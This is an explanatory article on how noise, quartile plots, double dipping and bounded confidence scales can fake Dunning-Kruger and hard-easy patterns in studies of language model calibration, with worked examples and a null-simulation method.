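# Statistical Artifacts That Can Fake Human-like Biases in Language Model Experiments

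## What it means to find a human-like bias in a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from some standard of good judgment, such as the rules of probability or a known right answer. Being systematic distinguishes it from ordinary error. A person guessing the weights of ten parcels is biased if nearly every guess is too high, but only inaccurate if some are too high and others too low. Psychologists have described many biases in people. Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. Framing occurs when people choose differently because the same option is worded differently, for instance when a doctor describes an operation by its survival rate rather than its death rate. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who score worst on a test to overrate their own skill the most.

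Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions in ordinary language, so a researcher can give them a psychologist's test almost unchanged. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) call this practice "machine psychology" in their paper *Machine Psychology*. The researcher treats the model as a participant in an experiment, varies the input, records the output and infers something about the process in between, without inspecting the network. The aim is to learn which mistakes a model makes and whether they form a pattern that would predict its answers elsewhere, whereas a benchmark ranks models by how many of a fixed set of questions they answer correctly.

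Researchers work this way partly for practical reasons. Many companies do not disclose how their models work, but outside researchers can still question the models. Even when the inner workings are open, Hagendorff and colleagues argue, behaviour is often too complex to predict from them, and behaviour is what users encounter. The results are also in demand. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, note that models' psychological profiles now bear on their usability, on safety assessments and on their use as substitutes for human participants. A model that shares people's biases might be a good substitute in a survey but give poor investment advice. Studying these biases does not require a view on whether models have minds. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose measuring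 stable regularities in behaviour and leave open whether models are conscious.

It is difficult to infer a bias from a model's behaviour. Hagendorff and colleagues recount that Binz and Schulz found some familiar human biases in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and that several later studies found such biases largely gone from newer models. The newer models may have reasoned better, or their training data may have included the classic test questions, and the answers would look the same either way. *Machine Psychology* therefore puts great weight on controls, because an experimenter has to rule out other causes of a behaviour before treating it as a sign of some property. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) adds that many psychological tasks rest on assumptions and cultural context that do not carry over cleanly to machines.

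### One experiment, step by step

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, used a common design. They drew 1,500 questions from each of four public question sets and gave them to four models. In each prompt, they gave the model a question and instructed it to answer and to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Suppose a model is asked which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options A (oxygen), B (nitrogen), C (argon) and D (carbon dioxide). The model calculates a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a token using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If B has a 60% chance and C a 40% chance at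 temperature 1, B's chance rises to about 69% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software picks B every time. Ghosh and Panday set the temperature to 0, as many experimenters do, because it makes results easier to reproduce. But the recorded answer is then B whether the model slightly favours B or gives it a probability near 100%.

Suppose a model replies "B, 95". The 95 is its stated confidence, the probability of being right that it reports when asked. The model generates this number as text, and it may differ from the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the letter B. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) compared the two in three models and found that token probabilities tended to be higher. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities fell on a multiple of 5%, whereas stated confidences very often did.

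The wording of the request can also affect the confidence a model reports. Michael and colleagues asked for the probability that the answer was correct, while Ghosh and Panday used a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 100 (absolutely certain). A model that guesses blindly among four options is completely uncertain, so it could follow the second instruction literally and answer 0, even though it will be right a quarter of the time. An analyst who reads that 0 as a probability will record underconfidence that came from the labels on the scale.

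In the last step, a program scores each reply by extracting the letter and the number, comparing the letter with the answer key, and storing a 1 or a 0 beside the confidence. Researchers must decide what to do with replies that do not fit the format. Michael and colleagues dropped replies that their program could not read, along with 54 in which the model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered successfully, which left 86 from a set of 230 logic problems from the American law school admission test.

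### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

Because errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap, researchers usually report expected calibration error as well. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the questions:

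ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of questions in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | −10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | +10 points |
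| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +15 points |

Mean confidence is 83.5% and accuracy is 75%, so the overconfidence gap is 8.5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 points. The two figures differ by 4 points because the model was underconfident in the first bin, which lowers the gap by 2 points and raises the calibration error by 2. A model can even have no overconfidence gap and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives 60% confidence on half the questions and gets 80% of them right, then gives 90% on the other half and gets 70% right, its gap is zero and its calibration error is 20 points.

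In their preregistered study of eleven models, the newest from 2025, Michael and colleagues found a mean stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. This 9-point gap depends heavily on the questions. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models gave 34.2% on average, and the correct figure was 9.6%. When it had to fall within twenty years, they gave 80.5%, and the correct figure was 92.0%. The same models were badly overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, so a researcher could obtain a gap of either sign by choosing the mix of questions.

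A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used it to rank fifteen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, answering 82.7% of the questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the models, at 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 with only 70.5% accuracy. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who picks at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²). A model that gets 75% right and states 75% on every question also scores 0.1875. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither scores 0, because the Brier score also rewards giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

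### Kruger and Dunning's study

The best-known claim about confidence and skill comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which reports four studies of Cornell University undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored the students by how well their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Each student also estimated their percentile among Cornell students in the ability to recognise what is funny, from 0 (the very bottom) through 50 (exactly average) to 99 (the very top).

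Kruger and Dunning then sorted the students by test score and split them into quartiles, four groups of roughly equal size. The 16 students in the bottom quartile scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Those in the top quartile placed themselves too low. The other three studies used tests with definite right answers and asked students, among other things, how their test scores would rank.

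| Test | Students | Bottom quartile, actual percentile | Bottom quartile, estimated | Top quartile, actual percentile | Top quartile, estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning, 20 questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| English grammar, 20 questions | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles in logic, 10 questions | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The columns of actual percentiles contain little new information, because the lowest quarter of any group averages about the 12th or 13th percentile by arithmetic, and the highest quarter about the 87th or 88th. The new information is in the students' estimates, which differed by only six points between the lowest and highest quarters in the logical reasoning test.

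The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly, and these results were less uniform. In the logical reasoning test they put themselves at the 61st percentile on average, 11 points too high, but their estimates of their raw scores were about right (13.3 questions against an actual 12.9). The bottom quartile did overestimate its raw score, at 14.2 against 9.6. Michael and colleagues set out the separate names psychologists give these errors. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others, overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, and overprecision is too much certainty that one knows the truth. Kruger and Dunning's percentile question measures overplacement. The confidence ratings in a typical language model experiment measure a blend of overestimation and overprecision, so even a faithful copy of the famous graph, with models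 in place of students, plots a different quantity.

### Pattern, explanation and artifact

People use the name "Dunning-Kruger effect" for two claims. The Dunning-Kruger pattern is that low scorers overestimate their performance more than high scorers do. The Dunning-Kruger explanation is that low scorers do this because they lack the skill to notice their own errors. Kruger and Dunning called this a dual burden. For example, writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as recognising one, so a person without that knowledge makes mistakes and cannot see them.

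The percentile tables support only the pattern, and Kruger and Dunning offered other evidence for the explanation. They had students from the bottom and top quartiles of the grammar study grade five classmates' tests, and the bottom group's grades tracked the true scores less closely (an average correlation of 0.37, against 0.66 for the top group). In the card-puzzle study, they taught half of the students how to solve the puzzles and then had everyone review their own answers. Bottom-quartile students who received the lesson lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 right answers to 1.0, while those without the lesson raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The bottom quartile actually averaged 0.3. This is good evidence that learning a method helps people spot earlier mistakes, but weaker evidence that missing skill accounts for the whole slope of the graph, because these students had failed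 nearly every puzzle and from the lesson they learned how to recognize this.

Kruger and Dunning conceded that regression to the mean makes some overestimation by the lowest scorers almost inevitable. People picked for an extreme score on one noisy measure tend to be less extreme on another. Kruger and Dunning still judged their result "more psychological than artifactual", mainly because the lowest scorers' errors were so much larger than the highest scorers'. Ghosh and Panday and *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) report that weaker language models overrate themselves more. These results likewise show a pattern, and explaining it requires separate evidence.

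An artifact is a pattern produced by how someone measured, scored, selected or plotted something, and not by the trait that the study claims to measure. For example, Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a personality questionnaire of 300 statements, and five of the models gave the same number in response to every statement. A model that always answers 4 on a five-point scale of agreement would score as anxious on a test made up of statements like "I worry about things". But it would also agree with statements like "I keep my cool", so its high scores on the first test, though real and reproducible, are no reason to call it anxious.

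The same holds for biases. If noise explains why low scorers overrated themselves, they still overrated themselves, and an employer who trusted their self-ratings would still hire badly. But the finding would no longer be evidence about how they think.

To tell the two situations apart, a researcher needs a null model, which is a simple description of what the data would look like without the claimed bias. For the questionnaire, the null model is "always answer 4". It predicts agreement with statements that describe anxiety and also with statements that describe calm, whereas an anxious respondent would agree with the first kind and reject the second.

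Expected calibration error also needs a null model, because it can never fall below zero. A perfectly calibrated model that answers ten questions at 80% confidence has an 80% chance of getting each one right, but it will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. On average, its score will be 0.97 questions above or below eight, which gives an average calibration error of nearly 10 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, that average drops to about 1 point. An observed error of 10 points is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration if the experiment has 1,000 questions, but chance alone would produce about that much error with ten.

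Experimenters who test a language model for human-like biases make many choices, and each can make the results show a bias that the model does not have. In a study of self-assessment, they choose which statistic to calculate and how to group and plot the scores, since noise and the ends of the scale shape the graph by themselves. In a study of probability judgments, they decide how often to repeat a question before treating two conflicting answers as incoherent. They also choose the order and labels of the answer options, the direction of the rating scale, the materials, the control conditions and the scoring rule. Finally, they decide what to count as one independent observation, since a thousand answers may come from a single model and a handful of scenarios.

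## What noise, bounded scales and quartile plots produce by themselves

Before collecting any data on self-assessment, a researcher can work out what Kruger and Dunning's graph would look like if low scorers judged themselves exactly as well as high scorers. The calculation needs only rough estimates of how much ability varies among participants, how much luck affects test scores, and how much people overrate themselves in general. The resulting graph usually slopes the same way as Kruger and Dunning's.

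### Regression to the mean in numbers

A participant's test score can be modeled as *x* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is the true score, meaning the average the participant would get over endless versions of the test, and *e* is the luck of this particular version. The self-estimate is *y* = *t* + *b* + *u*, where *b* is a bias that everyone shares and *u* is random error. The two random errors average zero, are independent of each other, and are as large for skilled participants as for unskilled ones. Unskilled participants in this model judge their own ability as well as skilled ones do, so it can serve as a null model.

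A test score depends partly on luck, especially when the test is short. If someone's true score is 50% and the test has 25 right-or-wrong questions, the standard deviation of the score (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points. It falls to 5 points with 100 questions and to 1.3 points with 1,500. Setting a language model's temperature to 0 makes it repeat its answer to a given question, but its score would still change with a different set of questions on the same subject.

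Suppose true scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and luck adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the test scores is 225 + 100 = 325. Reliability, the share of that variance that reflects real differences, is 225/325, or 0.69.

Now take everyone who scored 30. Some have a true score of 30 and had average luck. Others have a true score of 40 and were unlucky, or a true score of 20 and were lucky. True scores of 40 are more common than true scores of 20 in this population, so more of the group were unlucky than lucky. If the scores and errors follow bell curves, the average true score of people who scored *x* is

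mean + reliability × (*x* − mean)

For a score of 30 this comes to 36. The self-estimates of these people average *b* points more than that. Subtracting *x* gives the gap to expect between self-estimate and score:

expected gap = *b* − (1 − reliability) × (*x* − mean)

With *b* = 5, the expected gap is about +11 points at a score of 30 and about −1 point at a score of 70. Sorting the same population into quartiles by test score gives this:

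| Quartile by score | Mean score | Mean self-estimate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom | 27 | 39 | +12 |
| Second | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Third | 56 | 59 | +3 |
| Top | 73 | 71 | −2 |

This is the Dunning-Kruger pattern, even though everyone in this population overrates their ability by the same 5 points. The people who scored 30 have an average true ability of 36 and claim 41. They overestimate their score by 11 points, of which 5 come from overrating their ability and 6 from bad luck on the test.

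The error in the self-estimates, *u*, does not appear in the formula because it averages out within each group. It widens the scatter around the line but does not tilt it, unless it is large enough to push estimates to the end of the scale. The tilt comes from error in the test score, because the researcher used that score to sort people.

The formula also assumes that *e* and *u* are independent. A student who rates herself after a test may remember which answers were lucky guesses, so her estimate follows her actual score more than her true one, and the tilt shrinks. The tilt would also shrink for a language model that lowered its confidence on exactly the questions it got wrong. The formula therefore suits a question like "how good are you at logic?" better than "how many of these did you get right?", where it can overstate the artifact.

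### Why the low scorers' errors are larger

Regression alone should produce errors of similar size at both ends of the scale, which is the main reason Kruger and Dunning doubted that it could explain their lopsided result. Regression combined with a bias that everyone shares can produce that result. In the worked example, regression contributes +6 points at a score of 30 and −6 at a score of 70. Adding 5 points everywhere changes these errors to +11 and −1, so low scorers seem to overestimate themselves greatly and high scorers seem almost accurate. Krueger and Mueller (2002) proposed this account in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, where the shared bias is the better-than-average effect, people's widespread tendency to place themselves above the average. (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original study.) In their replication, the errors were no longer lopsided when they statistically removed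 either regression or the better-than-average effect. They also tested whether any of several variables carried an effect of metacognitive skill, the ability to judge one's own thinking, and found no evidence that any did.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, gave the idea a more exact form, which they called the noise-plus-bias model. Unlike the dual-burden account, the model implies that high scorers can judge themselves less accurately than low scorers. On a task that feels hard, people tend to think they are worse than others, so *b* is negative. With *b* = −5, the gap in the worked example is +1 at a score of 30 and −11 at a score of 70. Across twelve tasks, Burson and colleagues found this reversal on the harder ones, where the best performers were less accurate than the worst. On the moderately difficult tasks, the two groups were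 about equally accurate.

Test error alone cannot explain the slope of Kruger and Dunning's own graph. In their logical reasoning study, actual percentiles rose by 74 points from the bottom quartile to the top, while estimated percentiles rose by 6, a slope of 0.08. If students had known their true standing and only the test was noisy, that slope would equal the test's reliability, and a 20-question test with reliability that low would be nearly useless.

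The null model needs one more number. Let *k* be the amount by which self-estimates rise, on average, for each point of true ability. In the worked example it was 1. If people know something about their ability but hedge toward the middle, *k* lies between 0 and 1, and the formula becomes

expected gap = *b* − (1 − *k* × reliability) × (*x* − mean)

For the logic study, *k* × reliability is 0.08 and *b*, the students' average overestimate of their percentile, is 11. The formula gives a gap of +46 points for the bottom quartile and −22 for the top. The actual gaps were +50 and −18. One slope and one shared bias therefore roughly reproduce the lopsided result, with no need to assume that low scorers have less insight into their own performance. The agreement is not an independent test, because the slope came from the same two quartiles.

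A small *k* means that the students' percentile estimates barely depended on how well they reasoned. But a percentile also depends on how everyone else does, and Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017), in *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, point out that participants usually have little information about that. A student may know roughly how many answers she got right without knowing whether that is a good score.

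Researchers often call both mechanisms "regression to the mean", and Schimmack, on the website Replication Index, blames the label for much of the confusion in this debate. Lengthening the test makes it more reliable and so removes the tilt caused by luck, but does not change *k*.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, distinguish between two things that people confuse, a correlation below 1 and a slope below 1. The slope of self-estimates on scores equals their correlation multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If every participant gave an estimate halfway between their score and 50, the correlation would be 1 but the slope only 0.5. Low scorers would overestimate and high scorers would underestimate, even with no randomness. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show how large a gap to expect between estimates and scores.

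### Subtracting the score and then sorting by it

Researchers usually subtract each person's test score from their self-estimate to get the error, then sort people by the same score to see who made the largest errors. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The Persistent Irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call this double dipping. Any luck in the score affects both the error and the grouping. For example, an unlucky draw of questions pushes someone toward the bottom group and also makes their self-estimate look too high.

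The effect is easiest to see when scores and self-estimates are unrelated. Let *x* and *y* be independent, each with variance *s*². The covariance of *y* − *x* with *x* is then −*s*², because *y* contributes nothing and *x* contributes its own variance with a minus sign. The standard deviation of *y* − *x* is √2 × *s*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation of (*y* − *x*) with *x* = −*s*² / (√2 × *s* × *s*) = −0.71

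When overconfidence is measured as self-estimate minus score, it correlates with skill at −0.71 even if self-estimates and scores are uncorrelated, provided they have equal variances. A correlation that large would normally count as a strong result. If self-estimates and scores correlate at *r*, the figure becomes −√((1 − *r*)/2). It is still −0.45 when *r* is 0.6, which is a fairly strong relationship for a measure of this kind.

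Readers of a quartile plot rarely notice any of this, because they estimate *y* − *x* by eye. The plot shows only a steep line of actual scores and a flatter line of self-estimates. When the scores are percentiles, the steep line always passes through about 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. If self-estimates are random percentiles, their line is flat at 50, and the gaps range from +37.5 in the bottom quartile to −37.5 in the top.

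Averaging also removes the scatter. Suppose participants in one study name percentiles at random between 0 and 100, while every participant in another says "50". The two studies would produce nearly the same quartile plot, because the random guesses average about 50. Nuhfer and colleagues list this loss of information among six problems with the format. The plot doesn't show how individuals are distributed or how closely self-estimates follow scores, and a smooth pattern can come from a sample too small to be reliable.

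Sorting people by self-estimate reverses the pattern. In the random example, the quarter who rate themselves lowest give an average estimate of 12.5 but score 50 on average, so they underestimate themselves by 37.5 points. Gelman (2021), in *Can the "Dunning-Kruger Effect" Be Explained as a Misunderstanding of Regression to the Mean?*, recommends this direction, with actual results plotted against predictions, as the normal way to evaluate any prediction. For a language model, this plot shows how much a user should trust an answer given with 90% confidence. It has its own regression effect, so a researcher needs a null for it too.

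### What random numbers can and cannot show

Critics have been generating the pattern from random numbers for more than twenty years. Magnus and Peresetsky recount that Ackerman, Beier and Bowen did so in 2002 with two simulated variables that correlated at only 0.19. In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) built a random counterpart to a dataset of test scores and self-ratings in science literacy from 1,154 people. They plotted both datasets in a range of graph formats to learn what pure noise looks like in each. In the quartile format, noise produced the familiar crossing lines.

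Fix (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, turned the point into a popular essay. It imagines an experiment on 1,000 people in which the raw scores and self-estimates form a shapeless cloud. Plotting each person's error against their score produces a tight downward band, and the quartile chart shows an effect even larger than the original. The person in charge of the data then confesses to having lost it and put random numbers in its place. Fix concludes that the effect has nothing to do with human psychology, because *x* appears on both sides of the comparison and so correlates with itself. (Statisticians usually keep the word "autocorrelation" for a series that correlates with its own earlier values.)

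Jonathan Jarry writes in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real*, an article for McGill University, that random noise should not be able to reproduce a real effect of human psychology. In Jarry's example, comparing a person who tends to call heads with a computer that calls heads and tails at random would reveal the person's bias.

The example works for coins because a person with no preference behaves like the random computer. But a person with no bias about their own ability reports something close to their true score, so self-estimates should rise with scores. If *x* and *y* are independent, people know nothing about how good they are, which would be a remarkable finding. Several readers made this reply in the comments under Fix's essay, and one used height as an example. If people gave random answers when asked how tall they are, short people would overestimate their height and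 tall people would underestimate it, and nobody would dismiss that as an artifact.

Having *x* on both sides doesn't force a correlation either. If people estimate their scores with only random error, then *y* = *x* + error, and *y* − *x* is the error, which has no correlation with *x*. The −0.71 correlation depends on *x* and *y* being independent, and only data from the participants can show whether they are.

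The random data undermine the Dunning-Kruger explanation but, as Gelman points out, not the pattern itself. Suppose scores and self-estimates are both random percentiles. The bottom and top quartiles then each miss their actual percentile by about 40 points on average. Everyone is equally ignorant, but low scorers have more room to overestimate themselves and high scorers have more room to underestimate themselves. A quartile plot with crossing lines is therefore no evidence that low scorers have less insight than high scorers.

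Real participants' self-ratings are also far from random. In the science literacy data, they had a correlation of 0.60 with scores, and Nuhfer and colleagues rejected the idea that self-assessment is noise. If that correlation also holds for ranks, people in the bottom quartile should place themselves near the 27th percentile, about 15 points too high. Random self-ratings would be 37.5 points too high. Given the test's reliability of 0.84, luck on the test would explain roughly 6 of the 15 points. The rest would reflect imperfect self-knowledge, which may be no worse at the bottom than at the top.

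Fix also relies on a graph from the 2017 paper in which Nuhfer and colleagues grouped people by academic rank instead of test score. The gaps almost disappeared. First- and second-year students overestimated themselves by 2.1 percentage points, and professors underestimated themselves by 2.4. Luck on the test doesn't affect a person's rank, so this grouping removes the artifact. But rank is only a loose guide to skill (17% of the top quartile were first- and second-year students), so grouping by it would also shrink a real effect.

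Some participants may answer at random, and even a few can distort the results disproportionately. People who guess on a test with four options per question get about 25% right. If they also rate themselves at random from 0 to 100, their ratings average 50, so they appear to overestimate themselves by 25 points, and nearly all of them land in the bottom quartile. At 5% of the sample, they would make up 20% of that quartile and raise its average overestimate by about 5 points if its other members judged themselves correctly. Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, compared 11,229 real responses with the same number of simulated random ones. They estimated that at least 90% of participants had taken the test seriously, and that random guessers could account for nearly everyone who grossly overestimated their score. A small language model that cannot follow the instructions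 may produce the same combination of chance accuracy and arbitrary confidence.

### The ends of the scale

A scale that stops at 0 and 100 produces some of the pattern even when people know their scores apart from random error. Suppose someone's true score is 95 and the error in their self-estimates has a standard deviation of 10. About 31% of their estimates would exceed 100, by 6.4 points on average. Capping these at 100 lowers the average of all their estimates by 2 points, from 95 to 93. By symmetry, someone with a true score of 5 reports 7 on average. The first person seems to underestimate their score and the second to overestimate theirs, although both have the same random error and neither is biased.

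The effect shrinks quickly as true scores get further from the ends of the scale. For a true score of 80, the limit lowers the average by less than a tenth of a point, because only an error of more than two standard deviations would reach it.

Magnus and Peresetsky proposed that limits of this kind explain the whole Dunning-Kruger pattern. Their data came from 665 students who took a statistics exam in Moscow between 2016 and 2019. Halfway through the exam, each student predicted their final grade out of 100, and anyone whose prediction came within 3 points earned a bonus point. Magnus and Peresetsky then shifted each year's predictions so that their average matched the average grade. This removes any shared bias *b* and leaves only the slope to explain.

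Magnus and Peresetsky's first model is a censored, or tobit, model. It assumes that a student has an unobserved prediction equal to the actual grade plus random error. The student reports this prediction if it falls between 0 and 100, and the nearest limit otherwise. The only quantity to estimate is the size of the error, which Magnus and Peresetsky put at 12.5 points. With an error of that size, a student who gets 20 should predict 20.3 on average, so the limits hardly matter for a grade that low. The model also implies that some students will predict exactly 0 or 100, which the two researchers considered unrealistic.

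Magnus and Peresetsky therefore made the limits random. A student whose unobserved prediction is above 100 reports a number some random distance below 100, and one whose prediction is below 0 reports a number some random distance above 0. The model has three quantities to estimate: the size of the prediction error and the typical distance from the limit at each end. They estimated these in two ways.

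| Method | Prediction error | Retreat from 0 | Retreat from 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood (makes the individual predictions most probable) | 12.7 | 22.8 | 31.3 |
| Least squares (brings the model's curve closest to a smoothed average of the data) | 29.6 | 0 | 33.1 |

The likelihood version matched the smoothed average well for low grades and less well for high ones, where data were thin (only 14% of grades were above 60). The least-squares version matched the average almost perfectly, so Magnus and Peresetsky concluded that the pattern is a statistical artifact that needs no psychological explanation.

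They do not discuss that the least-squares model's near-perfect fit requires prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, whereas the actual differences between the students' predictions and grades had a standard deviation of 13. With the realistic error of 12.7, the extended model gives an average prediction of about 21 for a grade of 20 and about 78 for a grade of 80, which is a very mild Dunning-Kruger pattern. The retreat is also an assumption about behaviour, because a scale that ends at 100 prevents a student from writing 105 but does not make the student write 75, which is what the likelihood estimate implies on average.

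The paper shows that scale limits bend the graph in the Dunning-Kruger direction near the ends, and the null model for any bounded scale should include them. Its data do not show that these limits explain the slope in the middle, where luck on the test and hedged estimates have a larger effect.

For language models, the upper end of the confidence scale matters most because stated confidence tends to be high. A model that answers 98% of easy questions correctly can be overconfident by at most 2 points but underconfident by as many as 98. Any random variation in its confidence will therefore pull the average down, so an accurate model will tend to look underconfident compared with a weak one.

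### The hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect, another classic pattern in confidence research, has the same weakness as the Dunning-Kruger pattern. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident, or less overconfident, on easy ones. Researchers group people by score to show the Dunning-Kruger pattern, and group questions by how many people answer them correctly to show the hard-easy effect. In both cases, the accuracy used to form the groups is also subtracted from confidence to calculate overconfidence.

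A perfectly calibrated language model can show a hard-easy effect even when all topics are equally hard. Suppose that it has a 75% chance of getting each question right and always states 75% confidence. A researcher divides 1,000 questions into 40 topics of 25, calculates the accuracy for each topic, and calls the lower half hard and the upper half easy. By chance alone, topic accuracies will have a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The "hard" topics will average about 68% and the "easy" ones about 82%, so the model will seem overconfident by 7 points on the first group and underconfident by 7 on the second.

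Noise in confidence reports can also make accurate judgments look biased. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, examined why two research traditions disagreed. Studies that grouped judgments by the objective probability of an event found people underconfident, while studies that grouped them by stated confidence found people overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three datasets and obtained both results from the same data by changing the grouping. They then reproduced both with a model in which people judge accurately but random error distorts their reports.

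Grouping answers by stated confidence can make a model look biased when its errors are random. Suppose a model's true chance of being right varies between questions, with an average of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and its stated confidence equals that chance plus random error with the same standard deviation. Only half of the variance in stated confidence then reflects real differences between questions. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% will be right about 82.5% of the time, which looks like overconfidence, and those with 60% will be right about 67.5% of the time, which looks like underconfidence. The model's stated confidence is neither too high nor too low on average, but a user who relied on its 90% would still be right less often than expected.

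Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies that used general knowledge questions with two options, where confidence usually runs from 50% (a guess) to 100%. This scale allows only overconfidence on a trick question that most people get wrong, and only underconfidence on a question that everyone gets right. The hard-easy effect nearly vanished when Juslin and colleagues controlled for these scale ends and for the use of accuracy in measuring both difficulty and overconfidence. They also found that overconfidence depended on how researchers had chosen the questions, even after accounting for difficulty.

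Sampling luck in accuracy cannot explain every hard-easy effect. It could not have produced the one in Michael and colleagues' life-table task, because the experimenters set the difficulty in advance and knew the correct probabilities. From the hardest version to the easiest, the models' average confidence rose by only 0.56 points for each point that the correct probability rose, so *k* was again small. The models' probabilities followed the correct ones but stayed too close to the middle. This is a real calibration error, but it does not require a separate tendency toward overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

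The same hedging affects comparisons with others, in the opposite direction. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* attributes the effects of difficulty to statistical noise and to people's imperfect knowledge of their own and others' performance. Suppose that everyone expects to get about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is easy and everyone gets 8. After taking it, a person might guess 7 for themselves and only 6 for other people, because they know less about how others did. They have underestimated their own score but concluded that they are better than average. An experimenter who asks only one of these questions could report underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on which one they ask.

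### Simulating the null

The formulas above assume bell curves and ignore the ends of the scale. A short simulation avoids both simplifications and reproduces the planned analysis exactly. Clearer Thinking (2024), an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, ran simulations alongside a study of 1,817 Americans who completed intelligence tasks and guessed how they ranked. The simulations varied the amount of noise and bias in the self-estimates. The steps for a language model experiment are as follows.

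1. Draw a true accuracy for each case, whether a case is a model, a topic or a simulated person. Use as many cases as the real study will have and a spread taken from earlier results.
2. Generate each case's test score by drawing right and wrong answers at that accuracy, with the real number of questions. This puts the correct amount of luck into the score.
3. Generate the self-estimate as true accuracy plus a shared bias plus random error, with the same bias and the same size of error for every case. A pilot study can supply both figures. Cut off the results at 0 and 100, and round them if the real answers cluster on round numbers.
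4. Apply the planned exclusions, grouping and statistic without changing anything.
5. Repeat the whole process several thousand times and record the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
6. Run it again with self-estimates that hedge toward the average equally at every level of skill, so that *k* is below 1. A result outside the first range but inside this one shows poor self-knowledge in general, and gives no reason to think that the weak have less of it than the strong.

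The range is often wider than people expect. With the figures from the first worked example, 200 participants and an error of 10 points in the self-estimates, the gap in the bottom quartile should exceed the gap in the top quartile by 14 points on average, and about 95% of simulated studies should give a difference between 9 and 19. Even if a real study of that size reported a difference of 18 points, with a very small p-value against zero, the null model could still account for the result.

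## Choosing an analysis that noise alone cannot pass

A simulated null shows how much of a Dunning-Kruger pattern noise can produce. A researcher can also choose an analysis in which noise should produce no pattern. Psychologists and economists have proposed several such analyses since 2002. The results conflict, partly because the analyses test different claims. Some only remove the effect of luck on test scores. Others test whether low scorers have less insight into their own answers than high scorers. The Dunning-Kruger explanation requires this difference, but a quartile plot cannot show it.

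### Ranking on one test and measuring on another

Using a second test avoids double dipping. The researcher ranks people on test A, then measures the gap between self-estimate and score on test B. If she has only one test, she can randomly split its questions into two halves.

In the earlier example, everyone overrates their ability by 5 points and luck has a standard deviation of 10. The bottom quartile on test A averages 27 on that test. Their bad luck does not carry over, so they average 34 on test B. They rate themselves at 39, which is 5 points too high. The top quartile averages 73 on test A and 66 on test B, and rates itself at 71, also 5 points too high. Comparing self-ratings with test B therefore removes the slope and leaves the 5-point bias that everyone in this population actually has.

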